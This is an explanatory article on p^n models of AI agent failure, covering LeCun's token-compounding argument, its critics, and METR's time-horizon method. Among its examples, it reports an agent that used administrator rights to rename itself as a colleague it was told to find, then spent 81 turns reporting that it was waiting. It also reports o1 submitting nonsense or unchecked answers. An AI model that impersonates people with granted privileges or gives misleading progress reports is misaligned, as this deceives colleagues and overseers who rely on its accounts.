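# Multiplicative error models of long-horizon AI agent failure

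## The multiplicative model and its assumptions

A multiplicative error model is one explanation of why AI agents fail at long tasks. It treats a task as a chain of n steps, each with the same probability p of going right, so that the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. Because p is below one, the success rate falls quickly as n grows. For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish only a little over a third of 100-step tasks. Much of the formula's appeal is that it has only one unknown and is easy to compute. It is less clear whether it is true of agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over such lengths.

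An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to pass or fail, and its trajectory is the record of the agent's actions. A step is a unit for measuring a task's length. It may be a token (the small piece of text a model generates at a time), a tool call (one use of a program outside the model), a subtask, or a minute of the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

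*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one early error made the whole task fail. An agent in a simulated software company had four subtasks: find a colleague named Alex Turner, ask for the location of a code repository, copy the repository, and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never copied the repository.

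### From steps to runs

Write C1 for "step 1 goes right", C2 for "step 2 goes right", and so on. If the run succeeds exactly when every step goes right, the chance of success is the chance that all these events happen together. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any events whatever, splits that chance into a product:

P(C1 and C2 and … and Cn) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × … × P(Cn | C1, …, Cn−1)

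The upright bar means "given that". In the example, the chance of a running server is the chance that the agent finds Alex, times the chance that it asks properly given that it found him, times the chance that it copies the repository given both, and so on. With chances of 95%, 98%, 99% and 97%, the product is 89%. If all n factors have the same value p, the product is p^n.

The multiplicative model requires the chance of getting the next step right, given that every earlier step was right, to stay at p. This is slightly weaker than independence, which is often given as the requirement, because what would happen after a mistake does not enter the product. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule in this way to analyse a procedure that checks each intermediate result, retries the step if the check fails, and builds on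 the first result that passes. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that every retained result is correct. The bound is a product over the steps and does not require them to be independent. The success rate can equal the bound when errors are irreversible.

The table gives p^n for four levels of per-step accuracy, with the length at which success has fallen to one half.

| Per-step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success reaches one half at |
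|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 6.6 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. Set p^n equal to a chosen success rate s, take logarithms of both sides, and the result is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The horizon at success rate s is the number of steps n in the longest task that the agent completes at that rate. At a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, the 80% horizon is 22 steps, and the 99% horizon is a single step. The ratio between two horizons does not depend on p, because p cancels. If the model is right, any agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon and 69 times its 99% horizon. Anyone who has measured two horizons for one agent can therefore check the model without knowing p.

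If ε = 1 − p is the chance of getting a step wrong, then for small ε, ln(1 − ε) is very nearly −ε and the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. Halving a small error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon. For example, cutting errors from 1% to 0.5% raises it from 69 steps to 138. The approximation is less accurate when errors are common, and cutting them from 50% to 25% raises the horizon from 1 step to 2.4. An agent with 99.5% accuracy per step looks barely better than one with 99% on a test of single steps, but it can do jobs about twice as long.

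The formula can be solved for the reliability each step needs in a task of a given length. Liu and colleagues show that, for their procedure to complete N steps with failure probability at most δ, the error rate among accepted results must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For 90% reliability, this allows about one error in 950 steps in a 100-step task and one in 9,500 in a 1,000-step task.

### Length as a continuous quantity

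Researchers often measure task length in time, which is continuous, instead of in whole steps. The continuous case can be described with terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Let T be the length at which a run goes fatally wrong. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, which is the probability of success on a task of length t. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of failing in the next small unit of length, given no failure so far, divided by the size of that unit. Either one determines the other, because the hazard rate is the rate at which the survival curve falls divided by its height, h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t).

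If the hazard is a constant, λ, the survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and success decays exponentially. This is p^n again. Cut the length t into n equal pieces and give each a failure chance of λt/n; the chance of getting through them all is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get smaller. A step with accuracy p corresponds to a hazard of −ln(p) per step, or 0.01005 at p = 0.99.

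Under exponential decay, the success rate halves over a fixed task length, the half-life, which equals ln(2)/λ. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 71% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. Because the hazard is constant, an agent that has worked for three hours without a fatal error has the same chance of getting through the fourth hour as it had of getting through the first. With a falling hazard, its chance would be higher in the fourth hour, and with a rising hazard it would be lower.

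An engineer can leave a light bulb on and record when it fails. Agent benchmarks mostly record only a pass or a fail on each task, so the survival curve comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. That makes the curve harder to interpret for agents than for machines, because long tasks may differ from short ones in more than their length.

### Five assumptions

The formula p^n rests on five assumptions: every step is necessary, steps fail independently, all steps are equally hard, no error can be repaired, and "step" has a fixed meaning. Each can be false on its own, making the formula's estimate too high in some cases and too low in others.

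Agents take many steps that turn out not to matter, such as opening files they never use or running searches that find nothing useful. A mistake in such a step doesn't affect the outcome, and when a task has two good routes, failing on one may not affect it either. In the Alex Turner run, Wang and colleagues count 98 actions by the agent. Only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Putting n = 98 into the formula would make the task look far more fragile than it was.

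Steps are not independent when one cause makes many of them fail together. Suppose an agent misreads one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is right 99% of the time, so the formula predicts 37% success at 100 steps, but the true rate is 99% at any length. Success can also fall below the formula's prediction if accuracy drops as the trajectory gets longer. If models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, accuracy averaged over whole trajectories will include many steps taken after the run had already failed, and will understate p for steps with no earlier mistakes.

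*Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?* (Todinov, 2023) shows that calculating the reliability of a chain of parts from their average reliability always gives an overestimate unless the parts are equally reliable. This is because unequal numbers have a smaller product than the same count of numbers all equal to their average (the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means). For agents, the size of the overestimate depends on how difficulty is spread across steps. If every step of a 100-step task has 99% accuracy, the agent succeeds 36.6% of the time. If half the steps have 99.9% accuracy and half have 98.1%, the average is still 99% and the success rate is 36.5%. If one step has 50% accuracy and the other 99 have about 99.5%, the average is the same but the success rate drops to 30%. If one step is impossible and the rest are certain, the average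 is again 99% but the agent always fails.

Differences *between* tasks make the success rate on long tasks higher than the formula predicts from average step accuracy. Suppose that step accuracy is 99.9% in half the tasks and 98.1% in the other half. At 1,000 steps, the first group succeeds 37% of the time and the second almost never, so the pooled rate is 18%. The formula gives 0.004% with the average accuracy of 99%.

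The assumption that errors cannot be repaired seems the least realistic for agents, which see the results of their actions and can retry a command that returns an error. When repair is possible, p^n is a lower bound, and actual success may be well above it. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical 100-step task in which a check rejects half of all attempts, each step allows up to 12 attempts, and at most two in every 10,000 accepted results are wrong. Their bound guarantees a success rate above 95%, whereas a single attempt at each step would almost never finish the task. The check must be reliable, because in their analysis extra attempts reduce the chance of running out of tries but not the chance that an accepted result is wrong.

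If the other assumptions hold, steps can be grouped into larger units without changing the predicted success rate. A hundred steps at 99% are equivalent to ten blocks of ten steps at 90.4%. A problem arises when the number of steps depends on how the run went. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. In a plot of success against steps taken, long runs will therefore fail more often even if length does no damage, because the failures made them long. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a task's horizon as the number of decisions it requires, regardless of which agent attempts it, though someone then has to work out that number.

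### Where the product law comes from

The arithmetic is much older than language models. Parts are in series when the failure of any one stops the whole machine, and the product law says that such a machine's reliability equals the reliabilities of its parts multiplied together. The law is usually credited to Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, report that the first ten V-1 flying bombs all failed despite high-quality parts, and that Lusser, as a consultant to the project, derived the law to explain this. They add that it holds only "under special assumptions". Some of this account is doubtful, because it places the V-1 under Wernher von Braun, who worked on the rival V-2, and calls Lusser a consultant when he was one of the V-1's designers. By 1952 the law was in use in American missile engineering. Carhart (1952), in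 *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and that one with 300 works 5% of the time. His remedies included better components and standby ones. For example, two guidance systems that are each 75% reliable, either of which can do the job, are 94% reliable together. The assumptions suit a missile fairly well, because a burnt-out valve stays failed for the rest of the flight and an engineer can count the parts.

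### An inference without a test

Authors often use the formula to explain a disappointing agent result and go no further. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) is a clear example, and it reports enough detail to check the explanation. The study measures how well language models turn plain-English requests into queries for Joern, a program that analyses source code. It compares three designs on 20 tasks, with three repetitions of each. The model either writes the query itself, fills in a fixed form that ordinary code converts into a query, or works as an agent with five tools and at most ten steps. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from 2024, succeeded 43% of the time when writing the query itself, 58% with the form and 25% as an agent.

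Narasimhan's explanation is compounding error. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan writes that 90% accuracy per step "would yield roughly 59% end-to-end success", which he or she calls consistent with the observed gap. (59% is the figure for five steps; 4.8 steps gives 60%.) But the agent's success rate was 25%, and the 90% is an assumption, because the study did not measure per-step accuracy. A 25% success rate over 4.8 steps would require a per-step accuracy of about 75%, and some per-step accuracy will always fit a single success rate and average length. Narasimhan concedes that the hypothesis is "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

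Other results in the paper are hard to explain by task length. Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, took fewer steps, 3.1 and 2.8 on average, and did worse, at 15% each. A lower p for weaker models could account for that, but Narasimhan thinks they stopped before they had gathered enough information. If so, the step count reflects when the agent gave up more than how long the task was. With the larger model, 8 of the 60 runs hit the ten-step limit without producing an answer. Six of the 20 tasks defeated all three designs, including the two that have no chain of tool calls in which errors could accumulate. Narasimhan attributes those six failures to uncommon query operators and to reasoning that none of the models could manage. Excluding those tasks raises the agent's success rate from 25% to 36%, with no change in how many steps it took on the rest.

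## Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound token by token

In AI, the formula p^n is best known from Yann LeCun's argument about single answers. In 2023 LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models are "doomed" because they are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time and choose each token based on the ones before it. He argued that every token has some chance of spoiling the answer, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length.

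### The slide

LeCun made the argument in his opening statement for a debate on 24 March 2023, NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), and repeated it in posts afterwards. A page of Japanese notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts. In them LeCun treats all the token sequences that a model could write as a tree, which branches at every token. A smaller tree inside it contains the correct answers. If e is the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

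P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

This is the multiplicative model with each token as a step and p = 1 − e. LeCun added that training can reduce e, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers) may also reduce it, but that neither removes the problem.

LeCun (2023) also showed the formula on a slide in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT in July 2023, where he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He showed the same slide at Harvard in a lecture of the same title (LeCun, 2024).

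LeCun proposes a redesign in which a system would first search for a whole answer that best meets a set of goals. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that this might help because an energy-based model gives a single score to a complete sequence, so it makes no chain of commitments in which errors could compound. However, turning such scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible sequence, which is far too large to compute. LeCun's 2023 diagram of a dialogue system still ends with an autoregressive model that turns the planned answer into words, so the system produces tokens one at a time and relies on the plan to keep them consistent with the planned answer.

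### Leaving the tree

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. LeCun's slide gives no value for e, although whether the models are "doomed" depends on that value. The formula does not rule out training that makes e small enough for answers of any given length.

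The best-known reply is to the third assumption. It comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, and Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, whose own reply is discussed below, credit it to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can make a mistake, notice it, and still reach the right answer. In that case the probability of error rises and then falls, which Gwern takes as proof that errors do not simply accumulate.

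Whether this refutes LeCun depends on which texts belong in the smaller tree. Suppose a model adds a column of numbers, writes 417, notes that it forgot to carry, and ends with 427, which is correct. If the tree contains only texts with no false statements, the model left it at 417 and could not return, but few people who want the sum would care about an error the model corrected. If the tree contains every text that ends in the right answer, the model never left, because 417 could still lead to 427. Leaving is then irreversible by definition, so the formula's arithmetic holds. But a later correction can rescue almost any draft, so e is practically zero until the model commits to a final answer, and is therefore very different from the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

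The practical question is how often a language model corrects itself. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. If a language model goes off track at 1% of tokens and recovers at 10% of the tokens it writes while off track, it will be on track about 91% of the time however long it writes. Miranda suggests fitting both models to data from systems that include a verifier, such as a program that checks each line of a mathematical proof, but he reports no results.

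LeCun himself has qualified the independence assumption. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and he attached the same condition at the AI Action Summit, according to MCnad in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*. The product does not depend on independence, however. Exponential decay requires that the chance of a fatal error at the next token does not shrink towards zero as the text grows. If that chance were 1% at the first token, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, an answer of a million tokens would still be right about 87% of the time. LeCun's claim that a longer answer must fail therefore depends on e staying roughly constant.

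One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave a reason why e might not shrink. Language models first learn by imitating human text, which contains few examples of how to recover from mistakes that humans never make. A model's text also differs slightly from human text at each token, and over a long passage the differences add up until the model is continuing a text quite unlike anything in its training data. The participant's example was a chess game in which GPT-4 played sensible, legal moves for about 25 turns, then lost track of the board and proposed three illegal moves.

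Another participant answered that a long text can be improbable and still make sense, since nobody needs the model to write what a particular human would have written. The first participant partly agreed, and suggested that different abilities break down at different lengths. Grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, from which a model can learn to recover. Abilities that people seldom exercise in public, such as the work behind a scientific paper, would fail sooner. I find this the most useful form of LeCun's argument, because it makes e depend on something developers can change.

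### Key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that e is constant. In a sentence such as "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Meta", grammar nearly fixes the word "of", whereas the last word requires knowledge. They call tokens of the second sort key tokens: those whose correctness depends on distant context or on knowledge of the world. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens, with error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate e_non, then

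P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They then suppose that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, and that e_non approaches zero as context builds up. The table shows the results if key tokens fail 1% of the time and other tokens never fail.

| How many tokens are key | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
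| 9% of them | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| The square root of n | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| The natural logarithm of n | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| 20 at any length | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The most direct measurement they cite comes from Fang and colleagues, who compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. Long context made a large difference for about 9% of tokens in natural text. Models that predicted those tokens better also did better on long-context tasks (a correlation of −0.96 between prediction error and performance), while how well they predicted the other 91% had almost no relation to performance. In separate work, researchers could flip a model's decisions by changing a well-chosen 5 to 10% of its input tokens.

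This is good evidence that tokens differ in importance, but it doesn't show that decay is slower than exponential. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the second row of the table applies, so success still decays exponentially, with a half-life 11 times longer. Arbuzov and colleagues say in one place that the ratio of k to n is "small and stable" and in another that k grows more slowly than n. These claims conflict as texts get longer, and the measurement of 9% supports neither slower growth nor a ceiling. Even an error rate of 0.01% on the other 91% of tokens would by itself reduce success at 10,000 tokens to 40%.

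Concentrating errors at a few tokens does not help by itself either. By Todinov's inequality, an uneven spread of errors lowers the product of the per-token success probabilities when the average error rate is fixed. The gain in the two-rate model comes entirely from a lower total risk.

The paper bases its claim that k stops growing on a method that compresses a model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% of accuracy. But that result is about how much of the input a model needs to read, while the formula is about how many tokens it can write before going wrong. The paper's other main evidence is that asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that uniformly compounding errors would rule out such a gain, but I don't think they would. If each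 attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts scatter over a dozen different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common one, whatever caused the errors.

The paper acknowledges some of these limits. It describes itself as a synthesis and states that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark. It therefore offers a plausible alternative to a constant e, but the shape of the curve remains a conjecture.

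### Reasoning models and LeCun's position in 2026

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and often revise it. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers, so the models are trained on their own text, including its mistakes, which supplies some of the examples of recovery that imitation alone would lack. By the formula, a model that writes 10,000 tokens and is right half the time has an e of about 0.007%. Models solve many problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning first, whereas the formula implies that writing less should always improve their results.

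Success of this kind is weaker evidence for long texts that people will read in full, because a model can discard a mistaken step in its reasoning, but a false statement in a finished report stays there unless someone catches it. LeCun's arithmetic still applies when every part of a long output must be right and nothing checks it.

LeCun has not withdrawn the slogan, and he used it again on 10 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He left Meta late that year and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Brown University (2026) quotes him describing these as systems that can plan because they predict the state of the world that would follow from an imagined action. At a conference in June 2026, he called better language models "kind of a slow way" to reach human-level AI, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges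 the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered language models a dead end a month later.

His emphasis has since shifted, however. In a debate that The Decoder covered, he granted that predicting discrete tokens works for language, which has a finite vocabulary, but argued that it fails for the physical world. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* also quotes him as saying that language models are "becoming really good at generating code". That is awkward for his 2023 argument, since one wrong token can break a long program. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* still lists exponential error accumulation among his reasons, but it paraphrases him rather than quoting him. His present case rests mainly on what language models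 can't learn from text, and it could be right even if (1 − e)^n poorly describes how their errors accumulate.

### Tokens and actions

An agent's action consists of many tokens, but the error rate per action can't be reliably calculated from the error rate per token. If a command has 50 tokens and each is right 99.99% of the time, multiplying gives a 99.5% chance that the command is right. But an agent can write a flawless command that deletes the wrong file. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner carried out the renaming successfully; its mistake was choosing to do it. An agent can also spend a thousand tokens deciding on a ten-token command, and those extra tokens may make the command more reliable.

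Mistakes in actions can also be harder to undo than mistakes in reasoning. An agent that drops a bad idea before acting on it loses only time, but it can't unsend a message and may be unable to restore a deleted file. But the agent also sees the results of its actions. An error message or a failed test gives it information that it did not write itself, which LeCun's model does not include. *Why Energy-Based Models?* describes the setting of his argument as a "blind rollout", a description that does not fit an agent with working tools.

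Arbuzov and colleagues leave the link between tokens and agent steps to future work. Until someone establishes that link, a per-token error rate cannot substitute for an agent's per-step accuracy, and estimates of how agents' failure rates change with task length have to come from agents' results on tasks.

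## METR's time horizons and the choice of a unit for task length

The most widely used results on how agents' success changes with task length come from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to finish it. It estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

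A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest estimates, reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

### Tasks, human times and runs

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single actions that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. They include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). The last seven are machine-learning research problems, to which METR assigns a standard length of eight hours. A program scores every task, and METR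 converts continuous scores to a pass or a fail.

METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people. Its own staff did the shortest tasks, and contractors with an average of about five years' experience did the others. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which is less sensitive to one very slow person than the ordinary average. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

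Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because on many long tasks fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human attempts and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. They think this is too low, because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move to another task.

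Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the first study and six now. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but some changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

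### The fitted curve

METR fits a logistic regression to each agent's passes and fails. The method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the model with base-2 logarithms, so that one unit of length is one doubling:

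ln(S / (1 − S)) = α − b × log₂(t)

Here S is the success rate on tasks of length t, and the regression estimates α and b for each agent. At the 50% horizon, h, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so α = b × log₂(h). Putting this back into the equation and solving for S gives

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β = b / ln(2). Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β. If β is 1, for example, the odds are 1 to 1 at the horizon, 1 to 2 at twice the horizon and 1 to 4 at four times the horizon. The multiplicative model instead halves the success rate itself each time the task grows by another h. The table compares the two for an agent with the same 50% horizon.

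| Task length | Multiplicative model | METR's curve with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h/4 | 84% | 80% |
| h/2 | 71% | 67% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 25% | 33% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% |
| 8h | 0.4% | 11% |

The curves are close together for tasks up to the agent's horizon and far apart at several times that length, so telling them apart requires tasks much longer than the horizon. METR has plenty of such tasks for 2023 models but very few for 2026 models.

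Setting S to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Under the multiplicative model the ratio is 3.1 for every agent. The higher observed ratio may not count against the model, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve instead of measuring them separately. Errors in the human times flatten that curve and so raise the ratio, as do differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, regardless of what happens within a run.

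METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, the multiplicative model gives a 99% horizon of 3.1 minutes, and METR's curve with β = 1 gives 2.2 minutes.

The hazard rate of METR's curve follows from its formula:

hazard at length t = β × (1 − S(t)) / t

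With β = 1 and a one-hour horizon, the hazard of METR's curve is 1.7% per minute at the start, 0.8% at one hour and 0.4% at three hours. A multiplicative model with the same horizon has a constant hazard of 1.2% per minute. The hazard of METR's curve eventually falls for every value of β, though it rises at first if β is above 1. METR borrowed the curve from item response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams, and didn't intend it as an account of how runs fail. Because the formula cannot produce a constant hazard, a falling hazard in METR's fits is no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go. Testing for a constant hazard requires fitting an exponential curve to the same data, as Toby Ord did.

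### What counts as a step

Four common units of task length are human minutes, tokens, tool calls and subtasks. The table shows how the error rate per step depends on the unit for a hypothetical agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour of human time. The numbers of tokens, tool calls and subtasks in a one-hour task are invented.

| Unit | What it counts | Who uses it | Steps in a one-hour task | Error rate per step |
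|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Text the model writes | LeCun | 20,000 | 0.0035% |
| Tool call | Actions the agent takes | Narasimhan | 40 | 1.7% |
| Subtask | Intermediate results the job needs | Liu and colleagues | 5 | 13% |
| Human minute | Work a person would do | METR | 60 | 1.1% |

All four rows describe the same agent, which has a 50% chance of finishing the one-hour task. So "99% accuracy per step" is meaningless without a definition of the step. With 99% accuracy per token, an agent would have a 50% chance of getting through 69 tokens, about a short paragraph. With 99% accuracy per human minute, it would have the same chance of finishing a 69-minute task, and with 99% per subtask, a task of nearly 14 hours.

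An error rate converts simply from one unit of task length to another only if the hazard is constant and the units stay in a fixed proportion. If there are always k tokens to a minute, a hazard of λ per minute is λ/k per token, and the survival curve is the same except for the labels on its axis. If the hazard changes with length, no single error rate per step describes the agent in any unit. If the proportion between the units changes, a hazard that is constant in one unit varies in the other.

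Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, give an example in which the proportion changes. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that solvers usually tackle by writing a program. They took 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations at 50 problems, and used the five fastest human solutions to each problem as its human time. For each problem they divided all the tokens a model generated, in failed attempts as well as successful ones, by its number of successes. They then fitted the formula

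tokens per success = a × (human time)^c

The exponent c was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations with usable fits, so token use usually grew more slowly than human time. It was 0.64 for GPT-5.4, so a problem that took people ten times as long took the model only about 4.4 times as many tokens.

If GPT-5.4 had a constant hazard per token, its hazard per human minute would fall with problem length and would be 56% lower on a problem ten times as long. Its 50% horizon would be 5.8 times its 80% horizon. METR's ratios of 4 to 6 come from other models and tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a change of unit alone could produce a ratio that seems to contradict the multiplicative model.

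Holmes and Schmitt also fitted exponential decay in human time to the success rates and found moderate support for it. After they grouped the problems into bins, the fit explained 92% of the variation in the median configuration, but binning averages away differences between individual problems, which makes any smooth curve fit better. If the hazard is constant per human minute, it must rise per token for most of these models.

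Their exponents apply only to problems that a model solved at least half the time. Another drawback of tokens as a unit is that length in tokens is partly a result of failure, as it is for the repeated tool calls that Wang and colleagues describe. The median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. The main advantage of human time is that it does not depend on how the agent's run went.

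An agent's step count can also be misleadingly low. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, a 2024 model, and found that it gave up too early in 16, submitting nonsense or an unchecked answer. Only seven failed because of a reasoning mistake at a crucial step, which is close to the kind of failure p^n describes. In 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed (12 runs); o1 did so in two. The samples are small, but neither pattern looks like a single chance error in a long series of otherwise independent steps.

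Subtasks fit the multiplicative model most naturally, since a job fails if a necessary part is missing. Holmes and Schmitt cite the MATH² benchmark, whose problems each combine several mathematical skills. Solve rates on the benchmark were close to the product of the solve rates for the separate skills.

METR's measure of task length excludes the tasks for which multiplying success probabilities is safest. METR does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. But if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and a single wrong answer spoils the result, the chance of success is exactly p^1000. METR wants tasks in which each discovery changes what to do next, such as debugging a complicated system. A single mistake meant failure in very few tasks in its first suite, so an agent could often recover. The suite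 is therefore a hard test of the multiplicative model, which could fit the results poorly and still describe jobs made of many separate parts that must all be right.

### How well human time tracks difficulty

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in tasks' success rates, averaged over all the models they tested. But the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and almost any measure of effort would separate the shortest from the longest. After they removed the effect of length, the same tasks still tended to be unusually hard or easy for different models, with an average correlation of 0.38 between models. So the tasks differ in some way that human time doesn't capture. One candidate is what they call messiness, which they scored by counting up to 16 features, such as having no means of checking an answer. Each additional feature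 went with a success rate about 8 points lower than length alone would predict.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. In a small test on four issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Because the ratio varied between issues, switching from one group's times to the other's would change the relative lengths of tasks as well as rescale the unit. Agents' success matched the contractors' times better.

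In other tasks, the time a person needed was a poor guide to how hard the task was for an agent. One issue needed simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer under five minutes, yet the models failed all of about 30 runs. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave meaningless names to the files in a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. People now needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led o1 to search for the term "AR report", which did not appear in the file it needed. Without that term in the new wording, o1 searched more widely.

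Agents and people can also take different numbers of actions on the same task. METR says that agents often look up fewer things than a person would, and write code in one go that a person would write and revise in stages. A minute of human work therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chances for the agent to go wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They estimated how hard each of 228 tasks is for AI from how often each of 26 models solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

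To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some groups of related tasks and predicted results on the others. Their two statistical models did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and the curves were almost the same for the strongest AI models. The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the horizons of current agents.

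It matters more for hazard rates. If 30-minute tasks are hardly harder than 2-minute ones, the survival curve barely falls between them and the hazard there is close to zero. This is probably because METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for agents, and it does not mean that agents stop making mistakes after two minutes. The effect is largest for models with short horizons, whose results should best distinguish an exponential from a log-logistic curve because they have the most tasks far beyond their horizons.

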